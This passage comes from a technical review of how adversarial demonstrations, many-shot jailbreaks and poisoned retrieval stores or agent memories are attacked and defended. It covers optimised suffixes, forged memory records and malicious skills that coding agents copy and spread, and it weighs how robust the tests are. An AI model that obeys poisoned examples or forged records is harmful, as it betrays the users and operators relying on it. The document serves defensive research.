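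The explanation has the same weakness as the theory of short attacks. For a given embedding matrix, the formula gives a prediction for the trained model that shrinks towards zero as ε grows. A model that always answered zero would also satisfy this bound, because the O(1) term covers its error. The result is therefore compatible with a model that resists attacks by no longer learning from its prompt.

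The bound also suggests that very large and very small singular values are both harmful, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their variance to the training objective. They tested this on six models with six attacks, including optimised suffixes and PAIR. Each cell in the table gives the results before adversarial training, after continuous adversarial training, and after the version with the penalty, in that order. Attack success and win rate are percentages. The win rate measures how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

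| Model | Suffix success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
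| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

Continuous training protected against both kinds of attack, though it used neither. On Vicuna-7B, it lowered PAIR's success rate to 7.8%, while training on suffixes had left the rate above 40%. The two studies measured success somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Most of the models also lost a lot of quality, although Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its quality. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%, or to 29.1% with the penalty, and few developers would deploy a model after such a decline.

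The penalty may not have caused the better win rates on Vicuna and Mistral. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the objective a weight of 0.5 in ordinary continuous training but 0.1 in the version with the penalty, and a lower weight should preserve more quality by itself. Changing the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 made no consistent difference. A comparison with equal weights would show whether the theory led to a real improvement.

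### When the attacker alters the query

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, obtained a stronger guarantee for a different threat, in which the demonstrations are clean and the attacker changes only the query. The model has to sort inputs into two classes, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

The best defence is to rely on features that are hard for an attacker to cancel. Suppose that, for one class, one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. For the other class, the means have the opposite sign. The best ordinary classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. But an attacker can cancel the second feature's average signal by shifting it by 0.1. The best robust classifier adds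 a constant τ, which grows with the size of the attack, to each variance before dividing. With τ = 1, the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1, so the classifier relies mainly on the first feature.

Kumano compared the error of an adversarially trained linear transformer with the robust Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack, even if it knew the exact data distribution. With enough layers, training tasks and demonstrations, the transformer approaches this limit on tasks it has never seen. Its error exceeds the limit by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of training tasks and N the number of demonstrations. The transformer can't achieve this by shrinking every prediction towards zero, because its answer depends only on the sign of its output.

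The required number of layers, r, equals the number of distinct variances among the feature directions that help separate the classes. In this setting, if r is at least 2, standard training never reaches the robust limit, however large the model or the dataset.

Even in theory, robust training can permanently lower accuracy on clean queries. Robust prediction also requires more demonstrations. To get within the same distance of the best possible error, the ordinary classifier needs one demonstration, while the robust one needs a number that grows with √d.

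Six-layer transformers with ordinary attention showed the same trade-off in image classification tests. On pairs of unfamiliar image classes from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, it raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points.

This is good evidence that robustness can carry over to a new task without further adversarial training. It would be relevant to a film-review application whose users submit deliberately misspelled reviews. It does not extend to cases where someone has tampered with the application's examples, because the theory assumes they are clean.

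### Do deeper or wider models resist better?

Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding layers, but two other teams concluded that larger models are more robust.

*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies misleading examples that are true. GPT-2 normally completes a sentence about Rafael Nadal's best sport with "tennis". If the prompt first repeats that he is not good at basketball, the model eventually answers "basketball". The 12-layer version switched after two repetitions, the 24-layer version after eight and the 36-layer version after eleven.

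In their theory, the examples lie very close to the boundary between two classes and have the opposite label to the query. The model has trained only on ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues treat a transformer with L layers as taking L steps of gradient descent on its examples. Their bound on the error is

error ≤ c₁ − c₂ (1 − a/L)^L

where a rises with the number of misleading examples and falls with the length of the training prompts. More layers allow smaller steps, which the examples disturb less. If a is 0.9, the expression (1 − a/L)^L is 0.10 with one layer, 0.30 with two and 0.38 with eight, and it never exceeds 0.41. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few layers. In their experiments on linear transformers, accuracy still fell to 50%, no better than guessing, once there were enough misleading examples.

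The disagreement with Anwar and colleagues probably comes from differences in the attacks. Li and colleagues repeated the same kind of example for every model, so a model that learns more carefully can resist it better. Anwar and colleagues optimised their examples against each model separately, and a deeper model may simply have different weaknesses to exploit. The three versions of GPT-2 in the Nadal test differ in width as well as depth, so the test can't isolate the effect of extra layers.

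Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make a claim about width. They let the distribution of tasks shift by a distance ρ and derive

worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + O(1/N)

Here m is the dimension of each attention head. For a given loss of accuracy, the largest tolerable shift grows in proportion to √m, so making the heads four times as wide would double it. The demonstrations in this theory are untampered examples of an unfamiliar task.

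The argument for √m also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues show that the trained model performs ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that keeps the weights small. Neither the formula for ridge regression nor their limit on how sensitive the model's predictions are to the task contains m. The factor √(d/m) enters the proof through a separate assumption about how attention heads scale, so their central conclusion depends on that assumption.

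They also ran a test closer to what an attacker might do. They flipped some of the labels in prompts for 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight demonstrations, this share rose from 0.44 for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 0.51 for the 1.5-billion one and 0.59 for the 3-billion one. With four demonstrations, it was 0.60 for the 3-billion model and 0.57 for the 7-billion one.

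Scores above 0.5 are suspicious, first because the study's stated range of flipped labels ended at 0.5. Second, if most labels in a prompt are wrong, a model that follows its demonstrations should usually give the wrong answer, so a model that stays accurate must be relying on what it already knows about the task. This helps with mislabelled film reviews, but it would be a drawback for the film company, whose rule that any complaint makes a review "negative" conflicts with the usual meaning of the label.

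Across the 21 models, robustness had a correlation of 0.90 with clean accuracy. Part of this follows from the scoring, because a model whose clean accuracy is below 70% has no margin to lose. At most, the test supports the claim that a model must be competent at a task before it can be robust at it. Greater depth didn't reliably help either. A 24-layer Cerebras-GPT model tolerated a share of 0.20, while a smaller 12-layer one tolerated 0.30.

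Kumano's experiments may reconcile some of these results. With adversarial training, error under attack fell as layers were added, but a ten-layer model with standard training remained far from the best possible error. Extra layers may make a robust method possible without making standard training produce it. This has not been tested for attacks that alter the demonstrations instead of the query.

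### Which assumptions fail for deployed models?

In the regression task, an attacker can make a label as large as necessary. A film review can only be labelled "positive" or "negative", so an attacker cannot make one wrong label extreme enough to outweigh 99 honest ones. Applying the theorem about a single replaced example to a classifier would therefore overstate the effect of one wrong label. The theorem is a better guide to the risk of tampering with the input, because an attacker has much more freedom in changing text than in choosing between two labels.

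The guarantees against altered inputs depend on a limit to how far the attacker can move them. In the regression task, a small shift in an input changes the right answer only a little, but adding "not" to a review barely changes the text and reverses its meaning. Fu and colleagues point out that if each token has its own coordinate, swapping one token for another is always a change of the same size. But a synonym and an opposite are then equally distant from the original word, so the distance can't be used to tell harmless edits from ones that contradict the label.

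Most of these theories also assume that there are many honest demonstrations. The bound for short attacks requires the number of altered examples to grow no faster than the number of honest ones. That condition could hold for a shared set of film reviews in which an attacker has edited a few entries, but a many-shot attack may contain 200 harmful exchanges and no honest ones.

Most of the proofs also depend on linear attention, which makes it possible to write down exactly what the model learns. Deployed models use softmax attention, which weights examples in a more complicated way, and have other components that the theories omit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their link to ridge regression no longer holds with softmax attention. Some experiments with ordinary transformers gave encouraging results, but the formulas for how robustness grows with width or with the length of training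 attacks have been proved only for the simplified models.

A chat model may be easier to defend than the regression model in one respect, because it can refuse a harmful request even if it ignores the examples before it. The regression model needs its demonstrations to find the right answer, so it loses accuracy if it learns to discount them.

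## What protects examples drawn from retrieval and agent memory?

An application that retrieves new examples for every query depends on them for good answers, so training its model to discount them would defeat the purpose of retrieving them. The operator can instead control which examples enter the store, which ones go into a prompt, and how much any one example can influence the answer.

### How an entry gets chosen

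Retrievers typically compare the query's embedding with those of the stored examples, and many agents search their memory the same way. A memory record often pairs an earlier request with the solution the agent found. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, divide attacks on agent memory into two stages. The attacker first gets the agent to retrieve a poisoned record, and the model then follows it as it would any other example.

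A few malicious entries can be enough to compromise an agent's memory if they match the expected queries. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EVOMAL* with coding agents that save small programs, called skills, and reuse or imitate them in later tasks. They planted malicious skills in a library and counted the tasks in which the agent wrote the malicious code into a new skill and saved it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this happened in 19.6% of tasks when they planted one skill in a library of more than 200. The rate rose to 41.8% with eight planted skills, but only to 43.1% with sixteen. Matching the skills' descriptions to one family of tasks raised the rate far more than planting additional skills did, to as much as 86.7%.

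Retrieving fewer skills gave limited protection. The rate fell from 41.8% to 30.7% when the agent retrieved three skills per task instead of five. A larger library also helped, because the planted skills competed with more ordinary ones. With the same eight planted skills, the rate was 60.1% among 64 ordinary skills and 41.8% among 232.

### Does choosing similar examples help the defender?

Yu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing eight demonstrations for Llama 2 7B. The table gives average percentages over six classification tasks, and all columns after the first show attack success. BM25 ranks examples by the words they share with the query, while SBERT and Instructor compare embeddings.

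| How the examples were chosen | Accuracy before attack | Altered queries | advICL edits | Swapped labels | Half the store irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 79.9 | 59.0 | 24.1 | 88.8 | 4.0 |
| BM25 | 81.4 | 54.9 | 27.7 | 90.6 | 4.8 |
| SBERT | 83.2 | 54.9 | 31.5 | 91.2 | 6.4 |
| Instructor | 82.6 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 88.9 | 5.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.0 | 56.6 | 77.2 | 65.2 | 6.1 |

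The three retrievers lowered the success rate of attacks on the query by four to five points. If a user submits a misspelled film review, similar reviews with correct labels probably help the model work out what it means.

Yu and colleagues also conclude that retrieval makes a model more vulnerable when the attacker alters the demonstrations, because the model relies on them too much. The evidence for this is mixed. The advICL edits succeeded more often with retrieved examples, by 4 to 7 points, but swapping labels did about as much damage whether or not the examples were retrieved. A second version of the label-swapping attack succeeded less often on average with retrieved examples, but more often on three of the six tasks.

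The nearest-neighbour method was much more vulnerable to advICL than the others. It stores the model's output probabilities for each example, finds the stored examples whose probabilities are closest to the query's, and gives their labels 20% of the weight in the final answer. Small edits to an example can considerably change its stored probabilities and therefore its set of neighbours.

The last column gives only limited evidence of protection against an attacker, who would write entries that resemble the expected queries. The test included no such entries. The team replaced half of the store with examples unrelated to the task, which did little harm even when the application drew examples at random.

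### Putting altered examples in the store

Yu and colleagues propose DARD, a defence that resembles adversarial training but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The defender runs attack programs on correctly labelled training examples and keeps the altered versions that mislead the model. The defender then adds these to the store with their correct labels, rather than fine-tuning the model on them as in adversarial training. An altered query can then retrieve altered examples that show the model how to handle it. For example, a misspelled review might retrieve another misspelled review, correctly labelled "positive".

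The retriever may use only one version of each example in a prompt. Without this rule, most of the retrieved examples were variants of each other, which reduced accuracy and robustness.

The team tested DARD on the sentence-pair task RTE. Attack success is the average across three programs that alter the query. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Attack success without DARD | Attack success with DARD | Accuracy before attack, without → with DARD |
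|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1 | 63.0 | 71.5 → 74.4 |
| SBERT | 88.2 | 58.5 | 72.2 → 72.2 |
| Instructor | 82.5 | 71.7 | 73.3 → 71.3 |

The study reports a 15-point gain for SBERT with DARD over BM25 without it. The gain over SBERT without DARD is almost 30 points, but the attacks still changed more than half of the previously correct answers.

An adversarially trained model had an average attack success rate of 60.5%, so DARD with SBERT did slightly better. This comparison is unreliable because the study reports 77.22% both as the trained model's accuracy before attack and as one attack's success rate against it. If one of these is a copying error, adversarial training might have done better.

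The same three programs produced both the added examples and the attacked queries, so the test doesn't show whether DARD helps against an unfamiliar attack. The test also covers only altered queries, not a poisoned store. An operator who adopts DARD would have to exempt the added examples from any perplexity filter, because the filter might remove them for the misspellings that make them useful.

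### Answering from separate groups

When some of the retrieved examples may be poisoned, the operator can limit how many answers each one affects. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this with RobustRAG, a defence designed for factual passages. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer the query once from each group, and combines the answers. For a task with a fixed set of answers, such as labelling film reviews, it can take a majority vote.

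Suppose an application retrieves ten labelled reviews and splits them into five pairs. A poisoned review can influence only the vote of its own pair. In the worst case, each corrupted pair moves one vote from the winning label to the runner-up.

| Vote without an attack | One group corrupted | Two groups corrupted | Three groups corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4–1, answer survives | 3–2, answer survives | 2–3, answer changes |
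| 4–1 | 3–2, answer survives | 2–3, answer changes | 1–4, answer changes |
| 3–2 | 2–3, answer changes | 1–4, answer changes | 0–5, answer changes |

If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the answer is certain to survive c corrupted groups when

a − b > 2c

This holds whatever the poisoned reviews contain, even if the attacker knows about the defence. The operator can also apply the rule to the observed vote. If no more than one group is corrupted, a 4–1 result must have the same winner as the clean vote. A 3–2 result might not, so the operator could send it to a person for checking. The rule doesn't guarantee that the clean vote was right, since all five groups can make the same mistake.

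Xiang and colleagues tested majority voting on 100 multiple-choice questions, with ten passages per question, each in its own group. Mistral-7B answered 81% correctly without an attack. The researchers could prove that its answers to 71% of the questions would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one injected passage. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 78% and 69%.

Voting made the model 1.63 times slower on these questions and up to 3.65 times slower on other tasks. The slowdown was less than tenfold because the model read one passage per call instead of ten. In a test with short written answers, putting three passages in each group recovered seven points of accuracy that one version of the method had lost, but larger groups weakened the guarantee.

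The loss of accuracy could be greater with demonstrations than with factual passages. A single factual passage may contain the whole answer, but a pair of film reviews may not even show both labels. Majority voting also suppresses a minority of informative examples in the same way as a minority of poisoned ones. If only one of the ten reviews illustrates the film company's complaint rule, the model can learn the rule from only one of the five pairs, and the answers from the other four may outvote the answer from that pair.

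The guarantee also depends on the poison staying in a minority of the groups. If 10% of a large store is poisoned and the application draws ten examples at random, the chance that at least one is poisoned is about 65%, but the chance that poison reaches three or more of the five pairs is only about 5%. The risk is much higher if the retriever draws from the 10 poisoned and 19 clean reviews of one film that remained after screening in the earlier example. On average, 2.9 of the five pairs would contain a poisoned review, and an attacker could often win the vote.

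Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) retested RobustRAG on newer models in *DenialRAG*. They put one poisoned document in the store and retrieved five documents per question. On GPT-5.2, RobustRAG reduced the success rate of one attack from 92% to 16% on Natural Questions, a set of ordinary factual questions, and from 99% to 36% on HotpotQA. The highest attack success rate with RobustRAG in any test was 44%, with Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA.

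One poisoned document in five shouldn't outvote the other four if each of those supplies the right answer. But many HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one document, so several clean groups may have lacked the facts needed to answer. This is probably why the defence did worse on HotpotQA. Xiang and colleagues had left multi-document questions to future work. A classification rule that takes several examples to learn could cause the same problem.

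### When a poisoned procedure has no rival

When agents search for instructions on an unusual task, they often find only one source and have nothing to compare it with. Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied this in *Poisoned Playbooks*, using agents that investigate software vulnerabilities. They added false write-ups to a collection of 8,651 that the agents searched. They counted a false write-up as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on a claim that appeared only in that write-up.

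They tested Claude Opus 4.6 on false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities. The model rejected the three claims about well-documented vulnerabilities. It accepted all seven about vulnerabilities published after its training data ended, where the claim concerned software behaviour that it couldn't check from the material provided. It rejected the remaining claim, about the database Redis, because it knew enough about how Redis works. An earlier model had accepted that claim.

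In separate exercises with no competing write-up, Claude accepted the false one in all five cases tested, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted it in all nine.

Park and colleagues attribute these results to whether the agent can refute a claim from the code in front of it, from what the model already knows, or from neither. They report that the agent almost always adopts a claim it can't refute from either source. But they assigned the real vulnerabilities to these categories partly according to whether the agent adopted the claim, so some of the agreement between the categories and the results is circular. The difference between well-documented and new vulnerabilities is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the categories.

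Retrieving several sources substantially reduced adoption of the false procedure when a correct source was available, but had no effect when there was none. Park and colleagues also told the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it couldn't, which lowered adoption from 100% to about zero on five exercises. The agent could fall back on the source code in those exercises, so the instruction may help less when the false procedure is the only guidance available. In that case, the researchers recommend that the agent look for more evidence or refer the decision to a person.

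If an attacker changes every stored example of the film company's complaint rule, even the most capable model has no outside source for the original rule.

### Comparing an agent's memories

Memory poisoning can be hard to notice because the attack and the harm happen at different times. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attack looks like an ordinary save and the harm looks like an ordinary lookup, so neither session contains the full evidence. Defences that examine one prompt at a time can miss the attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes work on dedicated defences as limited.

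*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a dedicated defence, A-MemGuard, which retrieves related memories, compares the reasoning each would lead to, and treats disagreement as a sign of tampering. A-MemGuard also saves lessons from the attacks it detects.

This comparison needs several independent records. The adapted version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, skips the check when there is only one record. The check can also fail when poisoned records outnumber honest ones. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) defeated A-MemGuard with forged records that supported one another, so the honest records became the exception.

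Liu and colleagues propose DREAM, which gradually reduces the influence of suspicious records instead of deleting them. Each record has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the agent ranks records by

score = w × cosine similarity to the query

Between tasks, DREAM adds a little random noise to each record's embedding and measures how stable it is and how well it stands out from the average of the whole store. It flags records whose combined score is unusually low for that store. Records that are stable and have proved useful regain weight. For all others, the weight falls in each round to

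new w = w × exp(−λ), where λ = λ₀ (1 + k s)(1 − u)

Here s is how suspicious the record is and u is how useful it has been, both from 0 to 1, while λ₀ and k are constants. If λ₀ is 0.05 and k is 9, a fully suspicious record that has never been useful would have a weight of 0.007 after ten rounds, so the agent would almost never retrieve it. A legitimate record that has never been useful would have a weight of 0.61, which could be a problem for rare but important examples.

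A poisoned record might also earn a high usefulness score if it leads to good answers until a trigger appears. With u at 0.9, even a fully suspicious record would still have a weight of 0.61 after ten rounds.

Liu and colleagues report that DREAM reduced the success of backdoor attacks on a health-records agent by more than 95%. It ran up to 2.13 times as fast as A-MemGuard and used up to 37.7% fewer tokens. They assume that only a small fraction of the records are poisoned. DREAM sets its threshold for what counts as suspicious from the average and spread of the store it is checking, so an attacker who poisoned much of the store would also shift that threshold.

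The noise test may also be of limited use. The noise has the same spread in every direction, so apart from chance, how much it turns an embedding depends only on the embedding's length. If the retriever gives all embeddings the same length, as many do, the test can't distinguish poisoned records from clean ones, leaving only the comparison with the store's average to separate them.

### Checking records before the agent saves them

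Checking each record before saving it can keep bad ones out of the store. *MEMSAD* (2026) presents a detector that does this in about 2 milliseconds per new entry. A-MemGuard repeats its comparison for every query, and the computation required grows with the number of records retrieved. *MEMSAD* doesn't compare how well the two detect attacks, because A-MemGuard's code wasn't publicly available at the time.

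Karamchandani and colleagues built SENTINEL to stop their own attack, in which forged records claim that the agent has already carried out a safety check. SENTINEL applies simple filters, then hand-written rules that look for signs of forgery. Checking a new record takes less than a millisecond. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time on undefended agents, and SENTINEL reduced this to as little as 0%.

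SENTINEL wrongly flagged none of 326 legitimate records. If these were a random sample of what an agent normally writes, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. The same team designed both the attack and the rules, and left testing against attackers who fully know the system to future work. Fixed rules like these could be easier to evade once the attacker knows them.

The operator must also decide how strict such a check should be. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested health-records agents and found that a badly chosen trust threshold could either reject every entry or miss subtle attacks.

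### Skills that an agent copies

Removing the attacker's original entry may not be enough when agents write their own skills, because they can save new malicious ones. Wu and colleagues tested six models on 153 programming tasks. The agents saved a new malicious skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks, and their libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the researchers had planted. Three of the models kept writing malicious skills after the researchers removed the planted ones. Qwen3 was still doing so in 68% of tasks in the fifth round.

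The team tested detectors on the eight planted skills and on the copies that agents wrote. The table gives the results as percentages, with false alarms measured on 232 ordinary skills in the library and on clean skills written by the agents.

| Detector | Planted skills caught | False alarms in the library | Agents' copies caught | False alarms on agents' skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of known bad names | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
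| Code scanner | 100 | 8 | 85 | 19 |
| Code scanner, after a small change to the attack | 25 | 8 | 7 | 19 |
| Safety classifier | 25 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Prompt-injection classifier | 100 | 47 | 11 | 43 |

The prompt-injection classifier caught all eight planted skills but would also have flagged about 109 of the 232 ordinary ones. The code scanner did much better until the attack changed slightly. Three other checks on skills entering the library also failed, including a list of approved signers. Any check that examines only outside submissions will miss a copy that the agent writes afterwards.

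A short system prompt instruction to treat certain directions inside retrieved skills as untrusted, and not to reproduce them, worked far better. In the main tests, it lowered the rate of new malicious skills to 1.8% or less on every model. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, which was one failure in 15 tasks. Several attempts to disguise the attack succeeded no more than 1.3% of the time. Task completion did not fall significantly, but agents also copied harmless helper code less often, by up to 11.7 percentage points.

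This is a better result than most prompt-based defences achieve, but the instruction describes a pattern that this particular attack uses. Without the part about that pattern, the infection rate rose towards its undefended level. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also copied malicious code in 11.1% of tasks when the planted skills had nothing added to encourage copying.

To explain why some infections last, Wu and colleagues borrow a model from the study of epidemics. On average, each malicious skill leads to

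ρ = c × q × φ

new ones in the next round. Here c is the chance that the agent copies a malicious skill after retrieving it, q is how many times the agent retrieves the skill per round, and φ is the share of new skills that remain in the library. With c at 0.6, q at 2 and φ at 0.9, ρ is 1.08 and the infection can persist. Halving c lowers ρ to 0.54, and the infection dies out.

The formula is only a rough guide. It predicted a lasting infection on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the infection died out, probably because the copies suited only a narrow range of tasks and competed with each other for retrieval.

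### Recording where an entry came from

An operator can stop the spread without recognising malicious code by making q zero for everything the agent writes. Wu and colleagues propose a library in which the agent can retrieve only skills that a trusted curator has signed, while its own new skills are kept in quarantine until the curator approves them. A malicious skill that the curator signs by mistake can still do harm, but copies of it can't spread unless the curator signs those too. However, the agent can't reuse what it has learned until somebody reviews it, and a curator who relies on the detectors in the table may approve bad skills.

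Someone other than the writer of an entry has to sign it. In the attack by Karamchandani and colleagues, the forged records listed the agent as their source and were labelled as verified, so a check that relied only on those labels accepted them.

*MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that cryptographically attaches a trust label to each memory and records which earlier memories it came from. This helps when an agent summarises a poisoned web page and saves the summary. The agent wrote the summary itself, and the text may look no different from a summary of a safe page, so a filter that reads only the text could miss it. A record of the summary's origins would show that it came from an untrusted page.

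Such records also make it easier to clean up after an attack. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a system that links each skill to the records of past tasks that support it. If the operator deletes one of these records, the system excludes the dependent skills from search until somebody repairs them.

Provenance controls don't check whether a trusted source's examples are correct. If a contractor with permission to label film reviews gets the complaint rule wrong, every example they mislabel will carry a valid signature. The application will keep retrieving these as trusted examples until somebody notices the mistake. The company can then find all of that contractor's labels and anything the agent derived from them.

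## How much do the published tests prove?

A defence can stop every attack in a test and still fail in use, because the test includes only attacks the researchers chose. Many teams use a fixed set written before the defence existed. A real attacker can learn or guess how the defence works and design an attack to get past it. An adaptive test imitates this by giving the attacker knowledge of the defence and the time and computing power to exploit it.

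### Old attacks and attackers who adapt

The choice of test can greatly change the result. Wei and colleagues gave Vicuna-7b two example refusals. These stopped nearly all suffixes tuned on other models, but most attacks tuned with the refusals in place still worked.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks defeated most of the 12 published defences tested, usually more than 90% of the time, although most of the original teams had reported attack success rates near zero. StruQ was one of the 12, so the rates of 1% or less that Chen and colleagues measured after fine-tuning apply only to the attacks they tested.

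The 12 defences were meant for jailbreaks and hidden commands, so this is only indirect evidence about adversarial demonstrations. But they included filters, added instructions and training on attacks, which are also the main defences against adversarial demonstrations. Few defences against adversarial demonstrations have been tested against attacks designed to get around them. Paraphrasing, ICLShield and the warning on Claude 2.0 were all tested against attacks that weren't. The attack on Llama 3.1 with invented role tags was designed to get around the deletion of the real tags, but not the fine-tuning. RobustRAG is an exception because it has a proven guarantee.

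Fixed sets of attacks are still useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra calls this regression testing, which the company ran alongside new automated attacks. A fixed set becomes misleading when the developer has also trained on similar attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) warn that models quickly overfit to small collections of attacks and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

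An adaptive test can't prove that a defence works, because a better attacker might still succeed. On a selection of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. The human attacks came from a competition with more than 500 participants, so a single person might do worse than the software. But the result shows that a defence can survive an automated attack and still have weaknesses that people can find.

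### What a score of zero leaves open

Even a well-chosen attack can miss a weakness if the test is small. Suppose an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with probability p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^100. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, after a test with no successes:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

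If every attack attempt in a test fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. A tester would therefore need about 3,000 attempts without a success to rule out a rate above 0.1% at that confidence level.

In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, all 100 of the fine-tuned model's replies to one set with invented tags were appropriate, but the true failure rate on attacks of that kind could still be as high as 3%. A test of this size can also miss modest declines. With four demonstrations and real tags, the share of appropriate replies on Harmful 3 fell from 97% before fine-tuning to 92–93% afterwards, but the difference could be due to chance.

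A low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

An attacker could use a program to send a chat service 300 messages in a short time. Someone who plants film reviews in a company's example store may get only a few chances before staff notice, and may never find out whether the reviews worked. The same 1% is therefore a much greater risk for the chat service.

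The attacker may not need 300 different prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery had the model choose the most probable token each time, a method called greedy decoding, which gives one fixed reply to each prompt. Chat services commonly add some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different replies. If a model would comply with a prompt 1% of the time, greedy decoding would probably produce a refusal, but a user who resubmitted the prompt 300 times would probably get a harmful answer.

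Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on prompt injection against the model while it operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would have reached 98% after 20. Both figures would fit if, for example, every attempt failed in about a fifth of the scenarios and each attempt in the rest had about a 23% chance of success.

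An attacker who learns from failure can do better than the simple calculation predicts. In an experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker that could revise its attack after each response succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate attempts. To give a fair picture, testers should publish the success rate after several numbers of attempts.

### What a sound test should report

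Besides the number of attempts, a tester should state whether the attacker has the model's weights, its output probabilities or only its replies, and how many demonstrations the attacker can alter. Nasr and colleagues allow a lot of computing power because they want to know whether an attacker can break a defence at all. An operator also needs to know how much computing power and access an attack takes. An attack that requires the weights and the exact query is much less of a threat to a shared set of film reviews than one that works on any query.

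Some of the test attacks should come from a source that the developer didn't use in training. New prompts from the same attack program are a weaker test, since the model may have learned to recognise the program's patterns. Weaker attacks from a new source can make the defence look stronger than it is, so the tester should first confirm that they work on an undefended model.

For many-shot attacks, the test prompts should be much longer than the training prompts. Otherwise, a defence that only increases the number of demonstrations an attack requires will appear to stop it. Tests should also control for length, because *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found that a long context can by itself weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when the context is completely harmless. If a model fails after 300 harmful exchanges, replacing them with ordinary text of the same length would help show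 how much of the failure came from the demonstrations.

Accuracy on clean tasks shows whether the model can still learn from good examples, and the false-alarm rate shows how often the defence blocks legitimate ones. Neither is informative without the attack success rate, because a defence that does nothing has no false alarms and leaves accuracy unchanged.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why both kinds of error matter. On the most severe biology prompts, the safety score rose from 0.943 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 0.998 for Astra. On harmless biology prompts, the share of replies that avoided an unnecessary refusal fell from 0.989 to 0.978. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, but wrongful refusals doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. That may be worth accepting for such a large gain in safety.

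A tester who reports only an overall average could also miss false alarms that fall on one group of users. When Huang and colleagues poisoned a jailbreak classifier to target particular subjects, it wrongly flagged an average of 77.8% of harmless questions on those subjects and 4.7% on others.

The tester should record both the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful replies and the model's actual replies. The replies might all be safe at 50 demonstrations while the NLL of a harmful one falls steadily, which would suggest a longer prompt could succeed. But the NLL of one fixed reply can rise while the model complies in different words. Somebody should also read a sample of the replies, because automatic graders make mistakes and attackers can fool them. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

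The table compares five of the main tests on these points.

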